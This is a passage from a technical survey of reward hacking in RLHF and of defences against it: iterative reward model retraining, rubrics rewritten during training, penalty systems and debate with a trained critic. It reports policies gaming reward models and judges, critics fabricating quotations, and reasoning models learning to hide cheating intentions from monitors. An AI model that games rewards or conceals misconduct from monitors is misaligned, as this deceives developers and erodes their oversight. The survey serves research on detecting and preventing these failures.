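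Some of the advantage of pooling probably comes from having more data. By the fourth round, the pool contained four times as many comparisons as the first reward model was trained on. That first model may have had too few, since Gao and colleagues put the useful minimum near 2,000. But the amount of data can't explain the whole advantage, because training on the latest round alone used no more data than the first round did and still greatly reduced the collapse. Comparisons from a trained policy were evidently more useful than the same number from the original policy.

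Combining reward models from different rounds was less effective than pooling. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the latest one alone. When Wolf and colleagues increased the size to 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score came close to matching pooling by the fourth round. These methods also require running several reward models during policy training, whereas pooling adds computation only to reward model training.

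For most methods, the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Gao's formula predicts an equal gain from every round. The runs that restarted from the original policy do not test this prediction, because their distances do not accumulate across rounds. The runs that continued from the previous round's policy are a closer test, and they did much worse than the formula predicts.

Some exploitation remained after four rounds in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues measured it partly by comparing the distributions of training and reference scores, since an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. The two distributions at first became more alike as the policy moved towards the kinds of responses in the training data. In every round, they then became less alike at large KL divergences, most rapidly in the first round.

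### Starting again or continuing

Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. The original policy has not learned the shortcut, and the new reward model was trained on comparisons that expose it, so the shortcut may earn little reward from the beginning of the round. The restarted policy again produces the kind of responses it gave early in training, so the reward model must be accurate on these as well as on the exploited responses. Pooled data cover both, which may be another reason pooling worked so well.

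The drawback is that each round discards the previous round's policy training, including real improvements. Progress between rounds has to come from a better reward model, and the policy can improve only as much as one round of training allows.

Continuing from the last policy avoids that waste, but it often failed. Policies trained this way exploited the reward model again in the second round, and their average reference score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same data sampling method but restarted from the original policy improved in every round, so the difference came from the starting point.

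Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety after prolonged training. Honest work takes longer to recover when the policy rarely produces it. Suppose again that each step multiplies a response's share of the output by exp(0.01 × reward), and that the new reward model scores honest work 1 point above the shortcut. Honest work then takes about 220 steps to reach 50% of responses if it starts at 10%, and about 690 if it starts at 0.1%.

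If only one response in a million is honest, the calculation gives about 1,380 steps, but this assumes that the policy can learn from responses it almost never produces. At 500 responses per step, the policy would take about 2,000 steps on average to produce one honest response. The next round of comparisons would also contain almost no honest responses for people to prefer.

The third option is to start from a blend of weights:

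new start = (1 − η) × last round's starting weights + η × last round's final weights

With η at 0, the policy returns to its last starting point, and with η at 1 it continues from where it finished. Blending improved the average result in each round, but it could not recover the runs with the worst exploitation, and its results never matched those of restarting. Blending did benefit from the larger reward model, probably because less exploitation in one round left a better policy to blend into the next. Stopping each round before quality falls should help for the same reason.

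To avoid losing variety, Bai and colleagues showed crowd workers responses from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

### Repeated retraining at larger scale

Restarting the policy and pooling the data has also worked with a larger model. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter policy, each time retraining a preference model on all the past data and restarting from the initial policy. The resulting policy beat policies trained once on a fixed set of comparisons.

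The largest test, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a 9-billion-parameter policy and up to 200,000 simulated human choices. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The researchers at Google DeepMind compared four schedules:

- **One-off training.** They collected every choice from the original policy, then trained one reward model and one policy.
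- **Periodic training.** After every 25,600 choices, they trained a new reward model on all the data so far and restarted from the original policy.
- **Online training.** After every 64 choices, they made small updates to the existing reward model and policy.
- **Online training with selected pairs.** They also asked for choices between the responses whose comparison was most uncertain, according to 100 small networks attached to the reward model.

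All three alternatives did much better than one-off training. With selected pairs, fewer than 20,000 choices matched what one-off training achieved with 200,000. With human raters, that reduction would save months. Bai and colleagues took about five weeks to collect 22,000 comparisons from their weekly policies, and at that pace 200,000 would take most of a year.

Frequent retraining did not prevent collapse by itself. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse and going back to an earlier policy avoided it, but both gave worse results than a small change that Asghari and colleagues made to the update. If the reward model assigns a response a 90% chance of winning, the original update gives that response a push of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 and the response it is compared with a push of −0.4. The change adds a small positive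 number to both. If that number were 0.05, the pushes would be +0.45 and −0.35.

This may help because making one response less likely makes other text more likely, including text that nobody has compared. The extra push makes training rely slightly more on reinforcing responses in the training data and slightly less on suppressing them. If this explanation is correct, some of the earlier collapses came partly from how the policy learned, not only from errors in the reward model.

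Online training succeeded even though each step continued from a policy that had already been trained to exploit the reward model, as each new round did in the failed runs of Wolf and colleagues. Its reward model was more than 100 times as large as theirs, and it received new choices after every 64 prompts instead of after 6,000 training steps. The reward model could therefore correct a shortcut while the policy still produced alternatives. Asghari and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

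The simulator that supplied the choices also judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator would appear to have improved. The results therefore show that frequent feedback helps a policy satisfy its rater, but not whether the rater's judgments were correct.

### Refitting without new labels

Some of the benefit of retraining comes from refitting the reward model to the current policy, even if nobody supplies new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, periodically retrained reward models on the original comparisons but changed how much each one counted:

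weight = [P_now(y⁺) × P_now(y⁻)] / [P_original(y⁺) × P_original(y⁻)]

P_now and P_original are the probabilities that the current and original policies would generate a given response. A comparison counts nine times as much if both its responses have become three times as likely, and a quarter as much if both have become half as likely.

Retraining can help when a reward model is too simple to fit human preferences everywhere. Suppose extra length makes short answers better but long ones worse, and the reward model can only learn that length is good or that it is bad. It learns that length is good from the original policy's short answers. Once the policy writes longer answers, retraining gives more weight to comparisons between long answers, and the reward model learns that length is bad.

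In summarisation and chatbot tasks, the method did significantly better than training on a fixed reward model. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports faster training when a reward model continually adapts to the policy's current responses.

But reweighting adds no new evidence. If only two of the original comparisons involve a shortcut, the reward model's estimate of that shortcut still depends on those two, however heavily they are weighted. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the guarantee weakens as the policy moves toward outputs that the old data barely cover, which are also the outputs for which new labels are most valuable.

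### When retraining reinforces an error

Retraining can make a reward model worse if it fits the latest responses at the expense of others. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, simulated a policy that had to find the best point in a ten-dimensional space. Each round added five new examples, and the reward model trained on only the 50 most recent. The policy first moved towards the best point and then drifted away, even though the feedback was accurate. The drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and making the model larger helped considerably.

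Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy should take into account how its responses will change the reward model. For a reward model that learns from numerical ratings, one small training step on a response changes its score by about

−η × (r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

Here r is the current score, U is the response's true quality, η is the learning rate, and ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the reward model's weights. The score falls if the response is overrated and rises if it is underrated. A recent fall in the score is therefore a warning that the response may still be overrated, which suggests a correction:

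corrected score = latest score + γ × (latest score − previous score)

Suppose retraining lowers a flattering answer's score from 3.0 to 2.4 and raises a frank answer's score from 2.0 to 2.1. The flattering answer still scores higher after retraining. With γ at 1, the corrected scores are 1.8 and 2.2, so the policy learns from the frank answer instead.

The researchers tested a version for pairwise preferences on a 1-billion-parameter policy over 500 rounds. On 817 questions, a separate judge preferred the corrected policy 242 times and an ordinarily retrained one 201 times, with 374 ties. When the correction could also consult the model that supplied the preference labels, the corrected policy won 440 to 256. The larger advantage suggests that outside information helped more than predicting the reward model's next change.

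### Faults that raters do not notice

New comparisons correct only the errors that raters notice. Bai and colleagues found that their crowd workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. More comparisons from the same workers would teach the reward model to value such links more consistently. Gao and colleagues mention another example, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Most of the simulated experiments cannot measure this problem, because the same model supplies the labels and judges the result.

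Developers can help raters notice faults by giving them better instructions or more time, or by showing them responses designed to fool the reward model. Even then, retraining may leave other weaknesses. After Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on the faults they had found, adding penalties during policy training still improved the results.

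## Rewriting the scoring criteria during training

Collecting human comparisons can take weeks, while a policy can learn a new behaviour in a few dozen training steps. In a faster kind of responsive variation, a language model reads the policy's recent rollouts and writes new criteria or penalties as training continues. A judge then scores responses on these additions as well as the original objective.

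*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) illustrates the idea with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn full marks, although one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. A model that reads both answers can propose one criterion that rewards the useful addition and another that penalises the unnecessary remark.

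The useful addition is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded it would teach the policy an error. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each policy update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, which is a formal reason to add criteria. If a rubric omits criteria worth 10 points, adding correct ones worth 4 lowers this limit by 40%. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, and a mistaken one adds to the error.

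### When to add a criterion and when to drop it

Rezaei and colleagues add new criteria to a human-written rubric every time a prompt comes up in training. A language model compares eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into about eight criteria. These criteria are used only for that update.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy that searches the web and writes research reports with citations. The rubric writer reads all the responses to a prompt and the search results behind them, so it can draw on facts the policy has just found. It writes criteria for both strengths and flaws, and some of these criteria remain in use when the prompt comes up again.

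*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only criteria that have stopped affecting training. If all eight responses to a prompt fully meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score and cancels out under GRPO. The criterion writer replaces up to three such criteria with new ones that test for remaining differences between the responses. The judge then rescores the same eight responses before the policy update.

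| Method | What triggers a rewrite | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Every visit to a prompt | The human-written rubric | All new criteria, after one update |
| Shao and colleagues | Every visit to a prompt | The initial rubric, and the added criteria with the most varied scores | Added criteria with identical or less varied scores |
| Tian and colleagues | All eight responses fully meet a criterion | Every criterion that some response does not fully meet | Up to three fully met criteria |

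Rezaei and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses with those of a baseline model. Rewriting the rubric during training gave a win rate of 55.0%, compared with 46.4% for a fixed human-written rubric. The win rate reached only 48.1% when the rubric writer saw one response at a time instead of comparing responses. After correction for length, the win rate was 28.2% before training, 28.0% after training on the fixed rubric and 30.4% with rewriting. The fixed rubric's apparent gain therefore seems to have come from longer answers, and the advantage of rewriting shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4.

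Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks of long research answers from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9. Little of the improvement came from rewriting the rubric during training, since using only the initial rubric lowered the average by at most 2 points, though the gap grew as training went on.

In a small side experiment, a criterion added during training reduced a fault that few rubric writers would think to forbid. The policy trained repeatedly on one request for a survey paper, with a rubric that required only a mention of the first paper on the subject. Some responses included irrelevant Python code. The rubric writer added a penalty for this, after which code became less common than under the fixed rubric.

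Keeping the criteria with the most varied scores has two weaknesses. First, it can favour criteria that the judge applies unreliably. If the judge passes half the responses by chance, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. A criterion that catches a serious error in one response out of eight has a standard deviation of only 0.33, so it ranks lower. Second, the rule drops any criterion that every response fails. If all the responses copy text from their sources, the rule drops a criterion against copying when it is most needed, unless the writer proposes it again.

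Tian and colleagues avoid the second problem by keeping criteria that every response fails. They tested their method on video scripts with a 4-billion-parameter policy, averaging four training runs for each result. Their method scored 75.80, compared with 71.98 for fixed rubrics. An adapted version of the DR Tulu rule scored 70.37, but it lacked the web searches that informed the original method's criteria.

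The new criteria worked best when they targeted flaws. Criteria that described desired qualities gave a score of 73.96, and a mixture gave 74.63. In one group, all eight scripts contained every requested element. The replacement criterion was whether the plot explained its supernatural events. One script received no credit because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure but never explained the haunting. Criteria of this kind address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics, which seldom penalised faults.

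GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and scored the final scripts, so part of the gain could be specific to that model's scoring. Human raters provided some independent support. Five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts, and the majority preferred the script from the policy trained with flaw criteria in 38 pairs and the one from the policy trained on fixed rubrics in 13. The other nine pairs were ties or had no majority.

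Dropping a criterion that every response meets could let the policy forget it. Tian and colleagues checked this by applying the retired criteria to new scripts. At the end of the first pass through the data, 86.6% of scripts still fully met them, and by the end of training 90.4% did. Some of the drop from 100% is due to chance rather than forgetting. If each script has a 95% chance of meeting a criterion, all eight scripts in a group will meet it about two times in three, and the method will then retire it even though the policy still fails it 5% of the time.

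### Penalties for habits that a reward model overrates

These methods rewrite rubrics, but a policy trained on human preferences may not have one. Baldo and colleagues developed Dynalize, which keeps the reward model as the main measure of quality and subtracts penalties for habits that it seems to overrate:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The penalties change during training:

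1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 rollouts from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives their scores, a label showing which ones scored above their group's mean, and the current penalties.
2. This model, the *proposer*, looks for flaws in the higher-scoring responses and describes each one as a candidate penalty. It must find examples under at least two prompts.
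3. A second check discards candidates that overlap with existing penalties. At most one new penalty enters the *buffer*, the list of penalties in force.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, acts as the judge and checks every rollout against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the buffer when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it.

The proposer focuses on responses that scored above the mean because training already discourages the others. It runs in the background, so policy training does not have to pause for it.

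Baldo and colleagues tested the method on a 35-billion-parameter policy in two tasks, counselling and fiction. In counselling, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. For fiction, they used a reward model that Fein and colleagues had trained on votes for Reddit stories. They measured counselling quality with MindEval, in which a language model plays 50 patients and a judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6, and fiction quality with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which scores stories from 0 to 100.

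### What the policies did without penalties

In the counselling run without penalties, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of the habits that Dynalize had identified in its own run, and the average reply showed more than four. The fiction policy converged on a single theme, and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

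Habits also spread to the reasoning the policy wrote before its response, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning. For fiction prompts, the share of reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. GRPO reinforces the reasoning and the response together, so a phrase in the reasoning can spread just because it accompanies high-scoring stories. Baldo and colleagues warn that repetitive reasoning could make a model harder to monitor.

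Repetition of this kind is difficult to penalise because it only appears across many responses, and the judge scores each response separately. One reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and one galactic story may be what a reader wants. The proposer must therefore write rules for individual responses that reduce repetition across all of them. For fiction, it wrote a penalty for plots that raise the stakes to a cosmic scale. This covers part of the problem, but it does not penalise yet another story set in space if the stakes are smaller.

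### Results with Dynalize

| Task and method | Peak quality | Quality at step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Fiction, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Fiction, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize produced better responses but lower reward-model scores, as one would expect if the other policies got part of their scores from shortcuts. Quality still fell after its peak, but by 0.12 points instead of 0.32 in counselling and by 1.6 instead of 4.1 in fiction. In both tasks, the final Dynalize policy also beat the best checkpoint from training on the reward model alone, so stopping that training early would not have matched it. In the science runs with Rubric Dropout, by contrast, stopping at the peak worked much better than the defence.

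The results come from one training run per method and task, and only language models judged the results. The same model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged both benchmarks. When Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, Dynalize's advantage late in training was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. They did not report such a check for fiction.

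About half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid templates. That score was 2.52 without penalties and 3.66 with them, averaged over the last quarter of training. Clinical accuracy improved much less, from 3.54 to 3.73. The penalties were best at removing the mannerisms they described, but the smaller gains on the other four criteria suggest the conversations also improved in substance.

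### How large a penalty must be

A penalty makes a shortcut unprofitable only if it exceeds the amount by which the reward model overrates the shortcut. In the following example, reply A has no bad habits, and each of the others triggers one penalty:

| Reply | True quality | Overrating | Reward model's score | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: as good as A, opens with "Okay" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
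| C: as good as A, asks several questions at once | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| D: better than A, opens with "Okay" | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Before the penalty, training favours B over A by 0.3. Afterwards it favours A by 0.2, so the opening should become less common. C still leads A by 0.3 because the reward model overrates its questions by more than 0.5, so the penalty slows the spread of such questions without reversing it. D is the best reply of the four, but it ends up below A because the penalty for its harmless opening is larger than the amount by which the reward model overrated that opening.

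Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if one response scores 0.5 higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 62% of the time. A single penalty of 0.5 can therefore cancel the advantage of a habit that wins 60% of otherwise equal comparisons, but not one that wins 70%. Dynalize uses 0.5 for every habit, although a reward model is unlikely to overrate them all equally.

Overlapping penalties can together stop a habit when a single penalty is too small. Despite the check for duplicates, five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of why a technique works or a symptom matters. If all five were in force, a reply that triggered them all would lose 2.5 points. That would stop even a habit that the judge heavily overrates, but it could also make the policy less likely to give an explanation that would help the patient.

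The judge's mistakes weaken the penalty. On average, the habit costs

0.5 × (share of replies with the habit that the judge flags − share of replies without it that the judge flags)

If the judge flags 80% of replies that open with "Okay" and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the effective penalty is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. This is just enough to stop the opening in B from increasing the net reward.

### When penalties arrive and leave

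Dynalize can penalize a habit only after it appears in the rollouts. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose just as it did without penalties until a penalty explicitly covering such openings entered the buffer. The proposer listed conversational filler at step 47, nearly a quarter of the way through the run. The delay does little harm as long as the policy still produces other openings for training to reinforce.

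Some habits were already common at the start, such as crediting patients with insights they had not expressed. The proposer wrote its first counselling penalty for this habit at step 5. The common habits persisted at low rates to the end of the run, and their penalties stayed in force. Rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, so Dynalize retired their penalties.

The reward model still overrates the habit after the penalty is retired. In the example above, reply B would again get a reward of 1.3 and beat A the next time the policy produced it. The policy may also still occasionally show the habit. Even if Dynalize checked all 512 rollouts in a step, a habit present in one reply out of 500 would be absent from the batch 36% of the time.

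This seems to have happened in the fiction run. A penalty for excessive length entered the buffer at step 25, left, and returned with a revised description at step 45. Occasionally rechecking retired penalties would catch such a relapse sooner than waiting for the proposer to suggest the penalty again. The judge checks all the penalties in a single pass, so a longer list might add little computation, although it could make the judge's verdicts less accurate.

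### Learning to hide a habit

A policy can escape a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by disguising it. Suppose new wording lowers the share of shortcuts the judge flags from 80% to 40%, while its false-alarm rate stays at 10%. The effective penalty falls from 0.35 to 0.15, so a shortcut that the reward model overrates by 0.3 raises the total score again. Training then reinforces the disguise as it would any other change that raises the score.

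Similarly, when developers have penalised reasoning that reveals an intention to cheat, reasoning models have sometimes learned to leave the intention out and continue cheating. The monitor then reports fewer problems, and developers lose a way of finding the cheating.

Experiments with coding tasks have compared penalties with *screening*, which removes flagged responses from the policy update instead of lowering their reward. Penalties generally prevented cheating more reliably, because screening does not discourage related behaviour that the monitor does not flag. But when the monitor made many mistakes, penalties did more damage to the policy's legitimate work. In some runs where cheating emerged, the monitor had also become less accurate during training. One policy had begun to write much longer responses, which were harder for the monitor to check. There were too few such runs to establish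 that the policies had learned to evade the monitor.

Hiding a fault from the judge matters more for some faults than for others. If a policy stops opening its responses with "Okay" and no reader can find a substitute, the problem is gone. But wording that hides a false medical claim from the judge may also hide it from the patient. Most of Baldo and colleagues' penalties concern style, so their results are weak evidence about faults that remain harmful when nobody notices them.

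Dynalize has one advantage over a fixed monitor because its proposer keeps reading new rollouts and can describe a disguised habit as a new one. The proposer may have added five penalties for unrequested explanations because the policy kept rewording the explanations, or it may have described the same unchanged habit five times. The final count of habits per reply cannot show which happened, because it comes from the same judge that the policy trained against. The higher MindEval scores from two models with no role in training are better evidence that the policy did more than hide its habits.

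The proposer itself does not learn during training, unlike the rubric writers that some researchers train against the policy.

### Training on whole conversations

Some of these habits might come from training on one reply at a time. A reward model that scores a single reply cannot detect that the policy opens every reply the same way. If it were given a conversation containing the policy's earlier replies, it might penalize the repetition.

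Baldo and colleagues tested this in counselling. A language model played the patient, the policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation, and the reward was the average of the reward model's scores. Without penalties, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, but the MindEval scores stayed high with Dynalize. The proposer found 13 habits in this run. Several matched habits from the earlier run, including asking multiple questions in one turn and offering menus of options.

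The penalty rule for conversations may have made repetition harder to remove, because each kind of penalty counted only once per conversation, however many replies triggered it. Suppose the reward model overrates a habit by 0.8 in each reply that uses it, and the penalty is 0.5. Using the habit in one reply out of four raises the average score by 0.2, for a net loss of 0.3 after the penalty. Using it in all four raises the average by 0.8, for a net gain of 0.3 after the same penalty. Unless the reward model itself gave lower scores for the repetition, the policy would score highest by using the habit in every reply. Applying the penalty to each reply separately, and then averaging, would make the penalty grow with repetition, but a penalty of 0.5 would still be too small to offset an overrating of 0.8.

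### Retraining the reward model on the penalised habits

Dynalize produces a list of shortcuts with examples of each, which developers could use to repair the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. From saved rollouts, they selected responses that triggered no penalties and that the original reward model had scored in the top quarter. They paired each one with a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty, and labelled the unpenalised response as better. This gave about 15,000 corrective pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so before training a new reward model.

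The new model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. When a policy trained on it without penalties, quality rose and then fell as before, while the reward kept rising. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs is weak evidence of whether the repair worked. Accuracy on corrective pairs held out from training would measure this more directly.

Running Dynalize with the new reward model produced 15 penalties. Baldo and colleagues describe these as mostly different from the earlier ones, but at least six closely match earlier penalties, including those for multiple questions in one turn, menus of options, repetition of the patient's own words and unrequested clinical explanations. Some of the others are clearly different, such as the penalties for replies of only a word or two ("Night.") and for asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it.

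The recurring habits are evidence against premise 4, that successive judges do not share the error. Both reward models overrated these habits, even though the second was trained on corrective pairs meant to prevent this. The two models were closely related, since about two thirds of the second one's training data came from the first.

The unfamiliar habits show that premise 4 would not be enough even if it held, because a new judge can avoid its predecessor's errors and still make others that the policy can exploit. The repair may have caused some of these new errors. Most of the original penalties targeted some form of wordiness, so the corrective pairs may have taught the new reward model to favour short replies, including ones too short to be useful.

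The way Baldo and colleagues chose the pairs may have limited the repair. Every preferred response scored highly with the original reward model, so the new pairs could reinforce any bias that the penalties did not cover. No person compared the responses, so the experiment tested whether a reward model can learn from its predecessor's scores and a language model's list of faults. This is a weaker intervention than collecting new human preferences.

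A single retraining also cannot show what several rounds would achieve. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, most methods kept improving for about three rounds. Exploitation could shrink in the same way here if each round removed more shortcuts than it introduced, even if the first round looked like a failure. But the result is equally consistent with new shortcuts appearing indefinitely. Telling these possibilities apart would take several rounds of retraining, with human labels and more than one run of each round.

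## Training an opponent that looks for flaws

Dynalize's proposer searches for flaws in the policy's responses, but no reward teaches it to search better. An opponent that earns reward for exposing flaws can improve as the policy changes. This changes the objective even if the judge stays frozen. Suppose the judge reads a critique alongside each response. The reward for response y to prompt x is then

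reward(x, y) = average of J(x, y, c) over the critiques c that the opponent would write

The judge's scoring function J stays fixed, but an answer's score can change as the opponent's critiques change. For example, an answer with a subtle error might score 0.9 while the opponent misses the error, and 0.2 once the opponent has learned to point it out.

### A detector trained against a deliberate cheat

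One untested proposal borrows from generative adversarial networks, an older method of producing images. A generator makes images, a discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs, and each trains against the other. The usual aim is a good generator. To prevent reward hacking, developers would want the discriminator instead:

1. Train a generator to cheat for reward without looking as if it has cheated.
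2. Train a discriminator to tell the generator's outputs from honest solutions.
3. Train the ordinary policy, and penalise it whenever the discriminator detects cheating.

The discriminator should have an advantage over the policy because it learns from labelled examples and the generator's internal activations, while the policy learns only from an occasional penalty. It has also been trained against a model that was trained to fool it, so it should easily detect the policy's first, crude attempts at reward hacking. All three models can start from the same weights, so the discriminator should become more capable whenever the policy does.

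A generator could fool the discriminator by solving the problems correctly, which would teach the discriminator nothing. The proposal therefore gives the generator problems it cannot solve, such as programming tasks with crucial details missing. This works less well for open-ended text, because a good reply to an incomplete question can ask for the missing details.

The proposal also needs known good examples. Programmers can check code solutions and collect the honest ones, but for advice or fiction, developers would have to identify good responses without relying on the judge whose errors they want to correct. If the "good" examples contain flattery, the discriminator will learn to accept it.

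### Debate

Debate needs no such examples, because an opponent argues against each response and a judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model acts as the judge.) Each debate has four steps:

1. A *solver* writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
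2. A *critic* reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. A single policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles under different instructions and learns from both. The frozen judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that can solve about 67% of the problems itself. Kenton and colleagues chose a weaker judge to imitate a future in which each generation of models supervises the training of the next.

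Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. They accept even a dishonest critique if the solver's answers improve.

The researchers also trained the policy as a solver with no critic, using either the judge's votes or the true answers as the reward:

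| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge and training on the truth:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This percentage is sensitive to small changes in the results because the gap is small. It would have been 24% if the debate peak had been one point lower. The comparison pools three runs with the judge alone and four with debate, but it has only one run with true answers.

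Performance after the peak matters more in practice, because developers without true answers can't tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the solver did not develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

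Some of this stability may come from slower training. Debate used a quarter of the judge-only learning rate, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. If the runs were equally long, the debate solver may never have trained as much as the judge-only solver had when impersonation took over. A judge-only run at the lower rate would help to show how much of the stability comes from slower training.

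Two other results suggest that the critic did contribute. After about 40% of training, neither the solver nor the critic made clear progress against earlier or later versions of the other, so the solver seems to have settled rather than been slowly heading towards collapse. In preliminary runs, critics that were not trained gave no better results than the judge alone.

Debate also helped a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge sooner than the stronger one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critique helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Letting the solver answer made no difference with the stronger judge.

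### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic earns reward for every vote against the solver, whether or not the solution is wrong. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text by writing longer and longer critiques, and won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, because training can't favour correct solutions when they get the same zero reward as wrong ones.

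Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the contest balanced. The critic still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

Short critiques also leave less room for good arguments, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. Even without this problem, it may be hard to convince a judge of the truth. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the true answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict.

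They contrast their results with a concurrent study in which the critic exploited the judge much more. That study used easier mathematics problems, debaters with about 30 billion parameters and a judge with 8 billion. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a version with an extra round, it first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. With a stronger judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

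The solver's accuracy still kept rising, which is possible because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose a harsh judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, while a lenient judge accepts 95% and 90%. On average, a correct solution earns 0.15 more reward than an incorrect one under the harsh judge, but only 0.05 more under the lenient one. A critic that makes the judge unfair can therefore still help the solver, as long as it lowers the reward for incorrect solutions more than for correct ones, but the difference in reward disappears once the critic wins every time.

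The concurrent study's main comparison used one random seed, and Kenton and colleagues point out that its policy could already solve most of the problems before training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on long reasoning tasks using a different form of debate, a game with provers and an estimator. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

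Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because its answers can be checked, which let them measure exploitation. They kept the true answers out of debate training. It is unknown whether debate would help as much with advice or fiction. A critic can point to the line where a calculation goes wrong, but whether a story's events justify its ending is a matter of judgement, so the judge may be less able to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a reference judge to measure quality on such tasks.

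### Opponents for open-ended text

Three systems that train an opponent on open-ended text rely on more than the opponent's power to persuade:

| System | What the opponent writes | What earns it reward | What ties it to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A short critique | Votes against the solution | A frozen judge |
| RLAC | One claim that is probably false | Confirmation that the claim is false | A check against Wikipedia |
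| EvoRubrics | A rubric | Separating answers, covering varied points, resembling a reference rubric and helping to improve answers | The reference rubric |
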